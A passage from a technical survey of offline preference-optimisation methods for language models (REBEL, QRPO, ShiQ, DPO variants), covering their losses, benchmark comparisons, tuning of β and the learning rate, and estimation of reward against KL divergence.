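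The paper compares training on the score gap with training on a binary label in two experiments. In the first, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained online on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the DPO loss applied to newly generated pairs. The KL divergences were similar, at 29.0 for REBEL and 28.1 for DPO. In the second, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for one round on the best and worst of five sampled answers per prompt. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%, but their uncorrected win rates were almost equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%.

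### QRPO: turning scores into quantiles

CoPG and REBEL need pairs of answers so that the prompt's value cancels in the difference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* changes the reward so that the value is known, which allows training on each answer separately.

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. If the rewards are normally distributed and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples, by the paper's calculation. But if the distribution has a known shape, Z can be calculated with a formula.

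QRPO gives every prompt the same shape by replacing the reward with a quantile. Let q(x, y) be the share of the reference model's answers to x that score no higher than y. If ties are negligible, a tenth of those answers have a quantile between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The quantiles of the reference model's answers are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like, and

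Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

Since Z no longer depends on the prompt, the loss for a single answer is

L_QRPO = ( q(x, y) − β log Z − βρ )²

This is DRO's squared residual with a constant in place of the value network.

At β = 1, Z is e − 1 = 1.718 and the value is log 1.718 = 0.541, so the target log-ratio for each answer is q − 0.541. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and the value is 0.770, and the optimal policy reweights answers much more strongly, as the table shows.

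| Quantile | Target log-ratio at β = 1 | Change in probability at β = 1 | Change in probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | × 0.58 | × 0.0005 |
| 0.25 | −0.29 | × 0.75 | × 0.006 |
| 0.50 | −0.04 | × 0.96 | × 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | × 1.23 | × 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.46 | × 1.58 | × 10 |

At β = 1, an answer has to outrank 54% of the reference model's answers to gain probability, and at β = 0.1 it has to outrank 77%. When β is small, even the best answer becomes only about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the optimal policy is never very far from that model. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence between them is 1.3 nats. According to the paper, the optimal policy resembles one that samples 1/β + 1 answers from the reference model and keeps the best, which means 11 answers at β = 0.1.

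The paper's training code drops the −1 from Z, which gives β log β + 1. This makes no practical difference at β = 0.1 or below. At β = 1, however, the shortcut gives 1 instead of 0.541, so no answer would gain probability.

The formula for Z also fails when only a few scores are possible. In the running example, A, B and C have quantiles of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At β = 1, the formula gives a Z of 1.72, but the true value is 2.04. The paper gives a separate calculation for such cases, which would include pass-or-fail scoring.

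Quantiles discard the size of the gaps between the original rewards. An answer that narrowly beats every reference answer and one that beats them all by a wide margin both get a quantile of 1. QRPO can apply a function f to the quantile to restore some of the original reward's shape. Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. In preliminary tests, using a logarithm for f gave slightly worse results than the plain quantile.

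### The cost of reference samples

Estimating a quantile requires scores for the reference model's own answers. The paper's experiments used between 1 and 20 such answers per prompt, generated before training. Three answers for each of 60,000 prompts would mean generating and scoring 180,000 answers. This is done only once, and the answers can also serve as training data.

With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average, but it reduces the numeric score to the result of one comparison.

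Whether more reference answers help depends on the training data. On Magpie-Air, a dataset whose answers come from a stronger model than the models being trained, one or three reference answers worked nearly as well as many more, since most of the training answers ranked near the top. When the reference model had written the training answers itself, performance kept improving as the number of reference answers grew. These self-generated answers gave better results than the stronger model's answers at β = 0.1, but the best results overall came from the stronger model's answers at β = 0.003.

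### QRPO against DPO, SimPO and REBEL

The chat experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tülu 3 project and Mistral 7B Instruct, with prompts from Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. The team trained 225 models for each method, varying the learning rate, β and the source of the answers, and selected the best on a validation set. The same reward model, ArmoRM, supplied scores to QRPO and REBEL and chose the winners for DPO and SimPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

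| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO led on Llama, beating SimPO by 1.4 and 2.8 points. On Mistral, it led by 0.4 points with one dataset and had no lead with the other.

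The team also trained the Llama model on LeetCode programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO, 26.1% with REBEL and 22.3% with SimPO. Supervised training on correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%.

REBEL's results make it less clear that numeric scores help. REBEL fits the exact gap between two scores, yet it trailed DPO by 4.1 points on LeetCode and was level or behind in all four chat comparisons. This contradicts REBEL's own paper, which reported an advantage over DPO. QRPO's chat models also used little numeric detail, because the Magpie-Air runs had one reference answer per prompt, which allows only two quantile values, and the UltraFeedback runs had three, which allow four. QRPO's advantage may therefore come from training on each answer separately, or from the limited range of its targets.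 Testing DRO and KTO, which also train on single answers, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the QRPO paper did not include them.

ArmoRM's training was designed to stop it from favouring long answers. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit reward still rose with length under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. The paper attributes this difference to converting scores into preferences, which loses ArmoRM's correction for length. QRPO's answers could still be long, however. Its Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 65.6% before correction for length, nearly 16 points above the length-controlled figure, which suggests that long answers helped it to win.

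### ShiQ: taking the value from the logits

CoPG, REBEL and QRPO treat a whole answer as one choice, whereas *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a choice. It adapts Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates a Q-value for every available action. A Q-value is the total reward still to come if all later actions are optimal. *ShiQ* also subtracts the KL penalty on later tokens from this total.

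A language model already produces a number for every possible next token, called a logit. Write s for the prompt and the tokens so far, a for the next token and ℓ(s, a) for its logit. The model's probabilities are

log π(a|s) = ℓ(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) = log Σ exp ℓ(s, a)

This sum covers only the vocabulary, so the model can compute it at every position, unlike Z, which covers every possible answer. ShiQ uses three steps to train the logits to serve as Q-values.

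**Making the policy easy to sample.** Let s′ be the text after adding token a. The optimal Q-values satisfy a consistency condition known as a Bellman equation:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log Σ π_ref(a′|s′) · exp(q(s′, a′)/β)

The last term is the value of continuing from s′, and is zero once the answer has ended. The optimal probability of each token is proportional to π_ref · exp(q/β). If the logits equalled q, generating text would require running both the policy and the reference model. ShiQ avoids this by making the logits equal to q/β + log π_ref, so ordinary sampling from the trained model gives the optimal policy.

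If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should leave it unchanged. But its logits do not generally satisfy the new equation. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes v but not the probabilities, so nothing in earlier training has made v consistent from one position to the next. If v falls from 12 to 9 after a token, the equation is off by 3β, and training would change the network to correct an error that doesn't affect the text it generates.

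ShiQ removes the problem by measuring everything relative to the reference model:

β[ ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a) ] = r(s, a) + β[ v(s′) − v_ref(s′) ]

When the reward is zero, both sides now start at zero. Clavier and colleagues prove that this shift, which gives the method its name, does not change the optimal policy.

**Passing the reward back.** Most answers receive a score only at the end. A loss that links each token to the next passes this information back by one position per update, so in a simple lookup table, a 200-token answer would need 200 updates before the score affected its first token. Adding up the equations from position t to the end cancels all the values in between. For an answer with a single final score, this gives the loss

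L_ShiQ = Σ_t ( r(x, y) − βρ_t − β[ v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ] )²

where ρ_t is the log-ratio of the rest of the answer from token t onwards. Every token now receives the final score directly. If tokens or turns have rewards of their own, the sum of the rewards still to come replaces r(x, y).

For the first token, the expression in brackets is DRO's residual, with β[v(x) − v_ref(x)] in place of the value network. ShiQ therefore needs only one scored answer per prompt and no second network. For each token, the reference model supplies its log-probability and v_ref, which can both be computed before training.

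ShiQ's guarantee depends on the same coverage condition as DRO's and CoPG's. With one answer per prompt, the network could reach zero loss by adding r/β to all the logits at every position, which would leave the probabilities the same as the reference model's. A second answer with a different score rules this out, because both answers share the same logits for the first token. When each prompt has only one rated answer, ShiQ has to rely on generalisation across prompts, as DRO does.

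### Testing ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues reused CoPG's test problem, which has three answers with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. ShiQ and CoPG both reached the optimal policy, ShiQ slightly faster, but DPO did not. DPO failed because the answer with the higher reward always won in the experiment's preference data, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model an answer with reward 2.5 would beat one with reward 2 only 62% of the time. With these preferences, the DPO loss keeps falling as the best answer's probability rises past its optimal value of 0.705 towards 1. A policy that always gives the best answer scores 1.95 on the reward-and-KL objective, compared with 2.13 for the optimal policy. If the preferences had been sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss would have been lowest at the optimal policy.

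The next test used a five-by-five grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. With a single reward of 7 in the far corner, DPO, CoPG and ShiQ all learned to reach it. When the reward was split into 4 on a square along the way and 3 in the corner, only ShiQ consistently collected both. ShiQ had information about where each reward was earned, while DPO and CoPG trained without it on pairs of whole paths, one from the optimal policy and one from a random policy. The result shows that this information helps, but it does not show that ShiQ would learn better than the other two methods if all three had it.

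The same distinction matters for a language model that calls software functions over several turns of a conversation. Clavier and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's R7B model on BFCL-V3, a benchmark that checks whether function calls produce the right outcome. Training with ShiQ, which used the reward for each turn, led to a higher total reward than training with multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. However, the dataset had only 200 examples, 40 of them for testing. A variant of ShiQ with one squared term per turn did as well as the full token-level loss, so the gain probably came from using the rewards for each turn.

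In single-turn tests on a 7B model, ShiQ matched CoPG, and removing the shift or the multi-step sum made ShiQ worse. REBEL has a multi-turn extension too. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, 2025) used it to train an 8B Llama 3 model that outperformed the 70B Llama 3.1 in long conversations with a simulated user.

### What each method needs

| Method | Scored answers for each prompt | Extra network to train | Rewards for individual tokens |
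|---|---|---|---|
| CoPG | Two or more, from any source | None | Uses only their total |
| REBEL | Two, normally new ones in each round | None | Uses only their total |
| QRPO | One, plus 1–20 from the reference model | None | Uses only their total |
| ShiQ | One, from any source | None | Uses each one where it occurs |

The choice of method also depends on where the scores come from. QRPO needs a reward model or a test that can score newly generated answers, so past user ratings are not enough. CoPG can train on past ratings if each prompt has at least two rated answers, while ShiQ needs only one per prompt.

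Errors in the scores also affect the methods differently. If a reward model scores a bad answer far too highly, CoPG, REBEL and ShiQ set a correspondingly large target for it, and only the KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards that answer. QRPO limits the effect of the error because it uses the answer's quantile, which cannot exceed 1.

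## Choosing the data, the starting model and the settings

Most published comparisons of offline objectives train on one of three public datasets. The labels in each determine which objectives can use it.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | About 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers | Language models | A person's choice between the two answers |
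| Reddit TL;DR summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Mostly language models | A person's choice between two summaries |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts with four answers each | A pool of language models | Scores from GPT-4 |

The first two datasets consist of pairs, so they can be used directly with DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and with KTO once each pair is split into a good and a bad answer. DRO, CoPG and ShiQ need numerical rewards, which UltraFeedback includes but a reward model must provide for the other two datasets. QRPO needs a reward model for all three datasets, to score the reference model's answers. The Reddit posts come with summaries written by the posters, which serve as examples for SFT.

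A correct preference label can still teach a model little if both answers are poor. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows several pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. In one, a user asks how to make baguettes at home. The preferred answer describes boiling flour and water into a paste, rolling it out and baking it, with no mention of yeast. The rejected answer recommends "this guide" but doesn't include one. In another, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith. The preferred answer offers two Wikipedia links, and the rejected one tells a long life story. Lee and colleagues consider this label close to a reversed one, but the life story appears to contain invented details, including her birth name, so the labeller may have been right.

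### Turning scored answers into pairs

Training DPO on UltraFeedback requires choosing two of the four answers to each prompt. One widely used version pairs the highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random from the other three. This discards the other two answers, five of the six possible comparisons, and the size of the gap between the scores of the two answers it keeps.

In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) measured what this loses. They sampled answers to each prompt from a pool of 16 models and scored them with a reward model. For their smaller models, they kept the eight best answers as positives and the eight worst as negatives, then discarded the scores. They tested four objectives that use the whole group. The simplest, All-Pairs, averages the DPO loss over all 64 pairs of positive and negative answers. The table shows average scores on 13 to 15 tests of mathematics,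 reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Training data for each prompt | Gemma 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random positive and one random negative | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| The best answer and the worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| The whole group (range over four objectives) | 31.8–32.8 | 50.9–52.0 | 57.5–59.6 |

The Gemma averages do not support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs. On the OLMo models, much of the gain came from pairing the best answer with the worst, which takes no extra work once the answers have been scored. Larger groups brought diminishing returns. On the 7B model, All-Pairs scored 50.6 with four answers per prompt, 51.7 with eight and 52.0 with sixteen.

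A group loss normally takes a lot of memory because it links all the answers, so ordinary code has to store every answer's intermediate results until it calculates the gradient. Leng and colleagues avoid this with an extra pass that computes each answer's implicit reward u without storing anything for gradients. They use these rewards to calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to each u, and treat the derivatives as constants c. They then minimise the sum of c · u, processing one answer at a time. By the chain rule, this gives the same gradient, and peak memory hardly depends on group size.

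### Who wrote the answers

An offline loss depends only on the probabilities of stored answers, so the source of those answers determines what the policy can learn. In the running example with answers A, B and C, the best answer, C, makes up 20% of the data generated by the reference model. If a weaker model generates the data and C makes up only 1% of it, a large error in C's probability barely changes the average loss, even though the optimal policy at β = 1 would give C 53% of the time.

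Good answers may also be improbable under the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference model produces a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy produces it at most about once in 45,000.

SFT on text similar to the preferred answers raises their starting probability. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the preferred Helpful and Harmless answers before running DPO. Alternatively, the starting model can write the answers itself and a ranking model can choose the pairs, as Meng and colleagues did with UltraFeedback's prompts. Those answers are all reasonably probable, but they can't be much better than what the model already writes. This fits the QRPO experiments, in which a stronger model's answers gave the best results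 only at a very low β, which allows large changes in probability.

### Coverage, loss shape and the base policy

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) formalise the role of the data. They treat offline training as ordinary loss minimisation, without relying on DPO's derivation, and measure each margin relative to a base policy. DPO and IPO use the reference model as the base policy, while the original SLiC-HF loss in effect uses a uniform one. In their analysis, the ideal policy minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's ideal policy is the KL-regularised optimum.

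Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the ideal policy and a trained policy whose loss is slightly above the minimum. The bound assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy and that log-probabilities stay within a fixed range. It depends on how well the data cover the ideal policy's answers and on the curvature of the loss.

The coverage constant compares the policy's average error on the ideal policy's answers with its average error on the stored ones. It is never larger than the highest ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal policy to its share of the data. In the example, that highest ratio is 2.6 when the reference model generates the data, and 53 when C makes up 1% of the data. The constant can be much smaller than this ratio if answers share features, because what the model learns from one answer carries over to others.

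Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. Where a loss is nearly flat, very different policies have almost the same loss, so we can infer little about the policy from a low loss. If z is β times the margin, the curvature of DPO's logistic loss is σ(z) · σ(−z), which falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.00066 at z = 7.3. The curvature of the squared loss, (z − 1)², is 2 everywhere.

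To test the theory, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the Reddit summaries, combining each loss with each base policy. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. β made little difference to the squared loss, so they report its results at 0.5. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the starting model. All four versions improved at a similar rate at first. Both logistic versions peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed close to their peak. By the end, the average margin was about 73 nats with the logistic loss and 5 with the squared loss.

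This supports using the squared loss for long runs, or saving checkpoints often with the logistic loss. It is weaker evidence that the squared loss has a better peak, because Tang and colleagues found similar peaks for six losses after a wider search over β, and the logistic loss's best β here was the lowest one tested.

Under the squared loss, the reference model was a slightly but consistently better base policy than the uniform one. Under the logistic loss, the two versions differed clearly only after both had collapsed. The uniform versions summed log-probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SimPO, which averages them.

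### β as target and as step size

β appears twice in the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin:

−β · σ(−β · margin)

β scales the margin inside σ, so a lower β requires a larger margin to express the same preference. It also multiplies every update, because it appears outside σ in the gradient. The slope at the start of training is −β/2, so cutting β tenfold puts the policy's target ten times as far away and makes its first steps a tenth as large.

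*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that this can reverse the usual relationship between β and KL. The main experiment trained Qwen3 4B on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, using the same learning rate for every β. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which scales each gradient only by the learning rate.

| β | KL per token (nats) | Average margin (nats) |
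|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

These KL figures are per token. At β = 0.003, the divergence for a 200-token answer would be about 200 nats.

Kruzhilov explains the peak by supposing that a pair stops affecting training once the size of its slope falls below some threshold τ. Setting β · σ(−β · margin) equal to τ gives the margin at which this happens:

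margin = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start and the policy hardly moves. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values. In this experiment τ is about 0.0006, so the peak is near β = 0.0028. The estimate of τ comes from the same runs, so the location of the peak is not an independent test of the theory, but the margin's rise and fall across the whole sweep fit the theory well.

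The same β can also imply different KL penalties on different datasets. DPO's β is λ/s, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and s is the amount of noise in labellers' choices. The preference data can determine only this ratio, so copying β from a dataset with consistent labels to one with noisy labels changes the implied λ.

### Why the loss cannot choose β

DPO's loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and one of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov produced this situation on UltraFeedback by doubling β and halving the learning rate:

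| Setting | Validation loss | KL per token (nats) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01, learning rate 1e-3 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| β = 0.02, learning rate 5e-4 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

The two runs have almost identical loss curves, but one policy moved about three times as far from the reference model and had a win rate 14 points lower. In similar pairs of runs on other models and datasets, the KL divergence differed by factors of about 2 to 10.

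The proposed remedy, called centred softplus, subtracts the loss's starting value and divides by β:

L = ( L_DPO − log 2 ) / β

Dividing the DPO loss by β leaves its minimum in the same place, but the slope with respect to the margin becomes −σ(−β · margin), which starts at −½ for every β. The learning rate then controls the size of the first steps, and β controls the margin at which the gradient fades. Runs with different margins also have visibly different losses. The change doesn't itself improve the model. With SGD, it is equivalent to DPO with a rescaled learning rate. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, which is not a significant difference.

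Most language-model training uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The division cancels any constant factor in the gradient, including β. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, which covers most DPO runs. The cancellation fails at extremely small values. With AdamW on UltraFeedback, the policy stayed close to the reference model at β = 10⁻⁶ but learned normally at 10⁻³. The experiments used models of about 3–4 billion parameters and trained only small added matrices (LoRA), so the thresholds may differ in full fine-tuning.

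AdamW does not remove the problem if the loss has a second term, such as GroupDPO's likelihood term for the preferred answer. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 then makes the preference term's initial gradient ten times smaller relative to the likelihood term's. Dividing the DPO loss by β keeps the initial balance fixed. IPO's loss, when written as (margin − 1/(2β))², has an initial slope of −1/β, so lowering β makes the initial gradient larger instead.

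### Adapting the penalty during training

DPO keeps both β and the reference model fixed. TR-DPO (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) updates the reference model during training, either by replacing it with the current policy at regular intervals or by repeatedly moving its weights part of the way towards the policy's. A full replacement resets every margin to zero, which restores the gradient that DPO loses as margins grow. However, the loss then measures distance from the latest reference model, so the policy can keep moving away from the original one.

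ε-DPO, the method from Lee and colleagues, keeps the reference model and adjusts β for each pair. It relies on a property of the optimal policy. Dividing β by λ changes the optimum from π\* to a policy proportional to

π\*(y|x)^λ · π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ)

Training can therefore estimate the policy for a nearby β from the two models it already runs. At each token, ε-DPO combines their logits:

(1 + ε) · policy logit − ε · reference logit, for the lower value β/(1 + ε)

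(1 − ε) · policy logit + ε · reference logit, for the higher value β/(1 − ε)

It then compares the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under the three policies. If the preferred answer's lead grows as β falls and shrinks as β rises, the pair gets the lower β. If the opposite happens, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

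If the probabilities were normalised over whole answers, the lead would change by exactly ε times the margin, so the test would only check whether the margin is positive. Normalising at each token adds a correction, so a pair with a positive margin can get a higher β. On average, the pairs that get a higher β have smaller margins, and Lee and colleagues argue that the larger gradient helps the model learn from confusing examples. An earlier method, β-DPO, instead raises β for batches with large margins.

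With ε = 0.01, two pairs in the same batch differ in β by only about 2%. But the changes compound, so 300 steps in which every pair received the lower value would divide β by about 20. Much of the benefit may therefore come from β drifting over the run rather than from treating pairs differently. Comparing the method with a preset schedule for β would test this.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

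| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – |
| TR-DPO, full replacement | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, gradual mixing | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so differences of a few points may be partly due to tuning. On Mistral 7B Instruct, ε-DPO scored 35.6% on the length-controlled measure, compared with 32.1% for SimPO, but 17.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.0% for SimPO.

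To compare performance with KL divergence, the team trained Gemma 2 2B on Helpful and Harmless dialogues at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. A ranking model, PairRM, compared each policy's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Both variants of TR-DPO moved further from the starting model than DPO and ε-DPO, and they won less often than ε-DPO at the same KL. ε-DPO also reached a higher maximum win rate than DPO. This doesn't show that ε-DPO beats DPO at every KL, and it comes from only four settings per method at one learning rate. Within a run on Llama 3, a larger ε made both KL and performance rise faster but gave worse results early on, possibly because the policy was still too far from its optimum for the estimates to be accurate.

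### An order of work

1. Look at the data before choosing an objective. Read a sample of pairs, check who wrote the answers, and estimate how often the starting model would produce something similar to the preferred ones. If several scored answers exist for each prompt, keep them all, and use the best and worst as a first set of pairs.

2. Run SFT if the starting model doesn't yet answer in the right form or gives the preferred answers very low probability. Lee and colleagues used one epoch at a learning rate of 2e-5 for Gemma 2 2B. Save the result as the reference model and compute its log-probabilities for the stored answers once.

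3. Choose the objective that fits the labels. DPO is a reasonable baseline for pairs, with IPO as an alternative if training has to run for a long time. Write down the exact formula, including whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities and whether it adds a likelihood term. Leng and colleagues found that term important: without it, one of their group objectives took OLMo 3 7B from 38% on mathematics at step 200 to zero by the end of training.

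4. Sweep β and the learning rate together. AdamW largely removes β's effect on the first steps, but the learning rate still determines how far the policy gets before its gradients fade. Four values of each give 16 runs, for example β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 with learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6. If the best result lies at the edge of the grid, extend it in that direction.

5. Save checkpoints throughout each run, since the best one may come early. Lee and colleagues saved one every fifth of an epoch, and Leng and colleagues tested theirs every 100 steps. For OLMo 3 7B trained on the best and worst answers, the highest validation score came at step 500 of 1,139. Compare checkpoints by the quality of newly generated answers and by KL, not by DPO loss. To compare the margins in TRL's logs across values of β, divide "rewards/margins" by β first.

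The settings below are starting points for the models and data shown. Each run used a batch size of 128 and lasted one epoch.

| Objective | Model and data | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-DPO, with ε = 0.01 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts | 0.01 | 7e-7 |
| ε-DPO, with ε = 0.01 | Mistral 7B Instruct, its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts | 0.01 | 3e-7 |
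| DPO | Gemma 2 2B after SFT, Helpful and Harmless | 0.01–0.5 | 1e-6 |
| DPO averaged over tokens, with a likelihood term | OLMo 3 7B after SFT, answers from 16 models | 2 | 1e-6 |
| DPO averaged over tokens, with a likelihood term | Gemma 3 4B after SFT, answers from 16 models | 10 | 1e-6 |

The β of 0.01 in the first two rows is also the best value Meng and colleagues found for plain DPO on those models. The values in the last two rows are larger mostly because of averaging over tokens.

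## Measuring reward against KL divergence

A method can usually gain reward by moving the policy further from the reference model, so reward alone cannot show which of two methods is better. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they noted that a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily an improvement. A fair comparison requires measuring both reward and KL divergence, at several distances from the reference model.

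### The frontier

In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policies for different values of β trace the reward–KL frontier.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.70 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.76 |

Suppose a training method produces a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. Its expected reward is 1.40, higher than the 1.35 of the optimal policy at β = 1. But its KL is 0.48 nats, and the best policy with the same KL has an expected reward of 1.49. The method has taken too much probability from B and too little from A, which a ranking by reward alone would not show.

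The slope of the frontier at each point equals β, so around β = 1 an extra 0.01 nats of KL adds about 0.01 of reward, and around β = 0.5 it adds about half as much. Close to the reference model the curve is very steep, and the gain in reward is roughly √(2 × KL × σ²), where σ² is the variance of the reward under the reference model. In the example, this formula predicts a gain of 0.32 at 0.08 nats, and the true gain is 0.33. Small errors in KL therefore matter most for policies close to the reference model.

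Nobody can compute the true frontier for a language model, so people plot an empirical version made up of the trained policies that no other policy beats on both reward and KL. If one method's curve lies above another's over the whole range, it achieves more reward at the same KL. If the curves cross, the choice between methods depends on how much KL is acceptable.

### How to take the measurements

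1. Set aside prompts that appear in neither the preference data nor the reward model's training data, and use the same ones for every method.

2. Sample responses from the trained policy at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. Other sampling settings produce a different distribution from the one whose KL is being measured. Quality at the settings that users will get needs a separate test. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, for example, a temperature of 0.7 gave higher rewards than 1.0 for nearly every model.

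3. Run the policy and the reference model over each response and add up the log-ratios of its tokens, including the token that ends the response. Token log-ratios of 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of 1.0 nats. Average the totals over all responses.

4. Score the same responses with a reward model that did not produce the training labels.

5. Repeat this for several values of β and several checkpoints from each run, and plot every policy as one point.

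The fourth step matters because a policy learns the errors of whatever labelled its data. If the same reward model then scores the policy, those errors count as improvements. A second reward model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Two models trained on the same comparisons may, for example, both favour long answers.

A limit on response length can also lower the measured KL. If responses are cut off after 200 tokens, the measurement covers only those tokens, and their KL can't exceed that of the full responses. A model that writes longer answers would then appear closer to the reference model than it is.

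### Estimating the KL

The average of summed log-ratios is the plain Monte Carlo estimate of the KL divergence. It is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the KL divergence itself cannot. In the running example at β = 1, a single sampled answer gives a negative estimate 47% of the time.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compare it with several alternatives. One of them, which John Schulman popularised in 2020 and many training libraries use, adds a term that averages zero:

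log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x) − 1

This expression is never negative. For the running example, the estimates from one sampled answer are:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Plain estimate | Schulman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | −1.03 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

Both columns average 0.32, but Schulman's values are closer together. This advantage disappears when the policy has made some responses much rarer. If a sampled response is 1,000 times as likely under the reference model, its log-ratio is −6.9 but the added terms add up to 999, so a single response can dominate the average.

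Amini and colleagues propose a different estimator, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the policy could have chosen. Write s_t for the prompt and the response up to position t. The exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions is

KL_t = Σ π(a|s_t) · log( π(a|s_t) / π_ref(a|s_t) )

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Adding up KL_t over the positions in a sampled response gives what statisticians call a Rao–Blackwellised estimate. It is correct on average, it is never negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. The only remaining noise comes from which text the policy happened to write. The extra arithmetic is small, because a language model has to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary anyway.

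To test the estimators, Amini and colleagues used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts and measured how much each estimate varied between repeats.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
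| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

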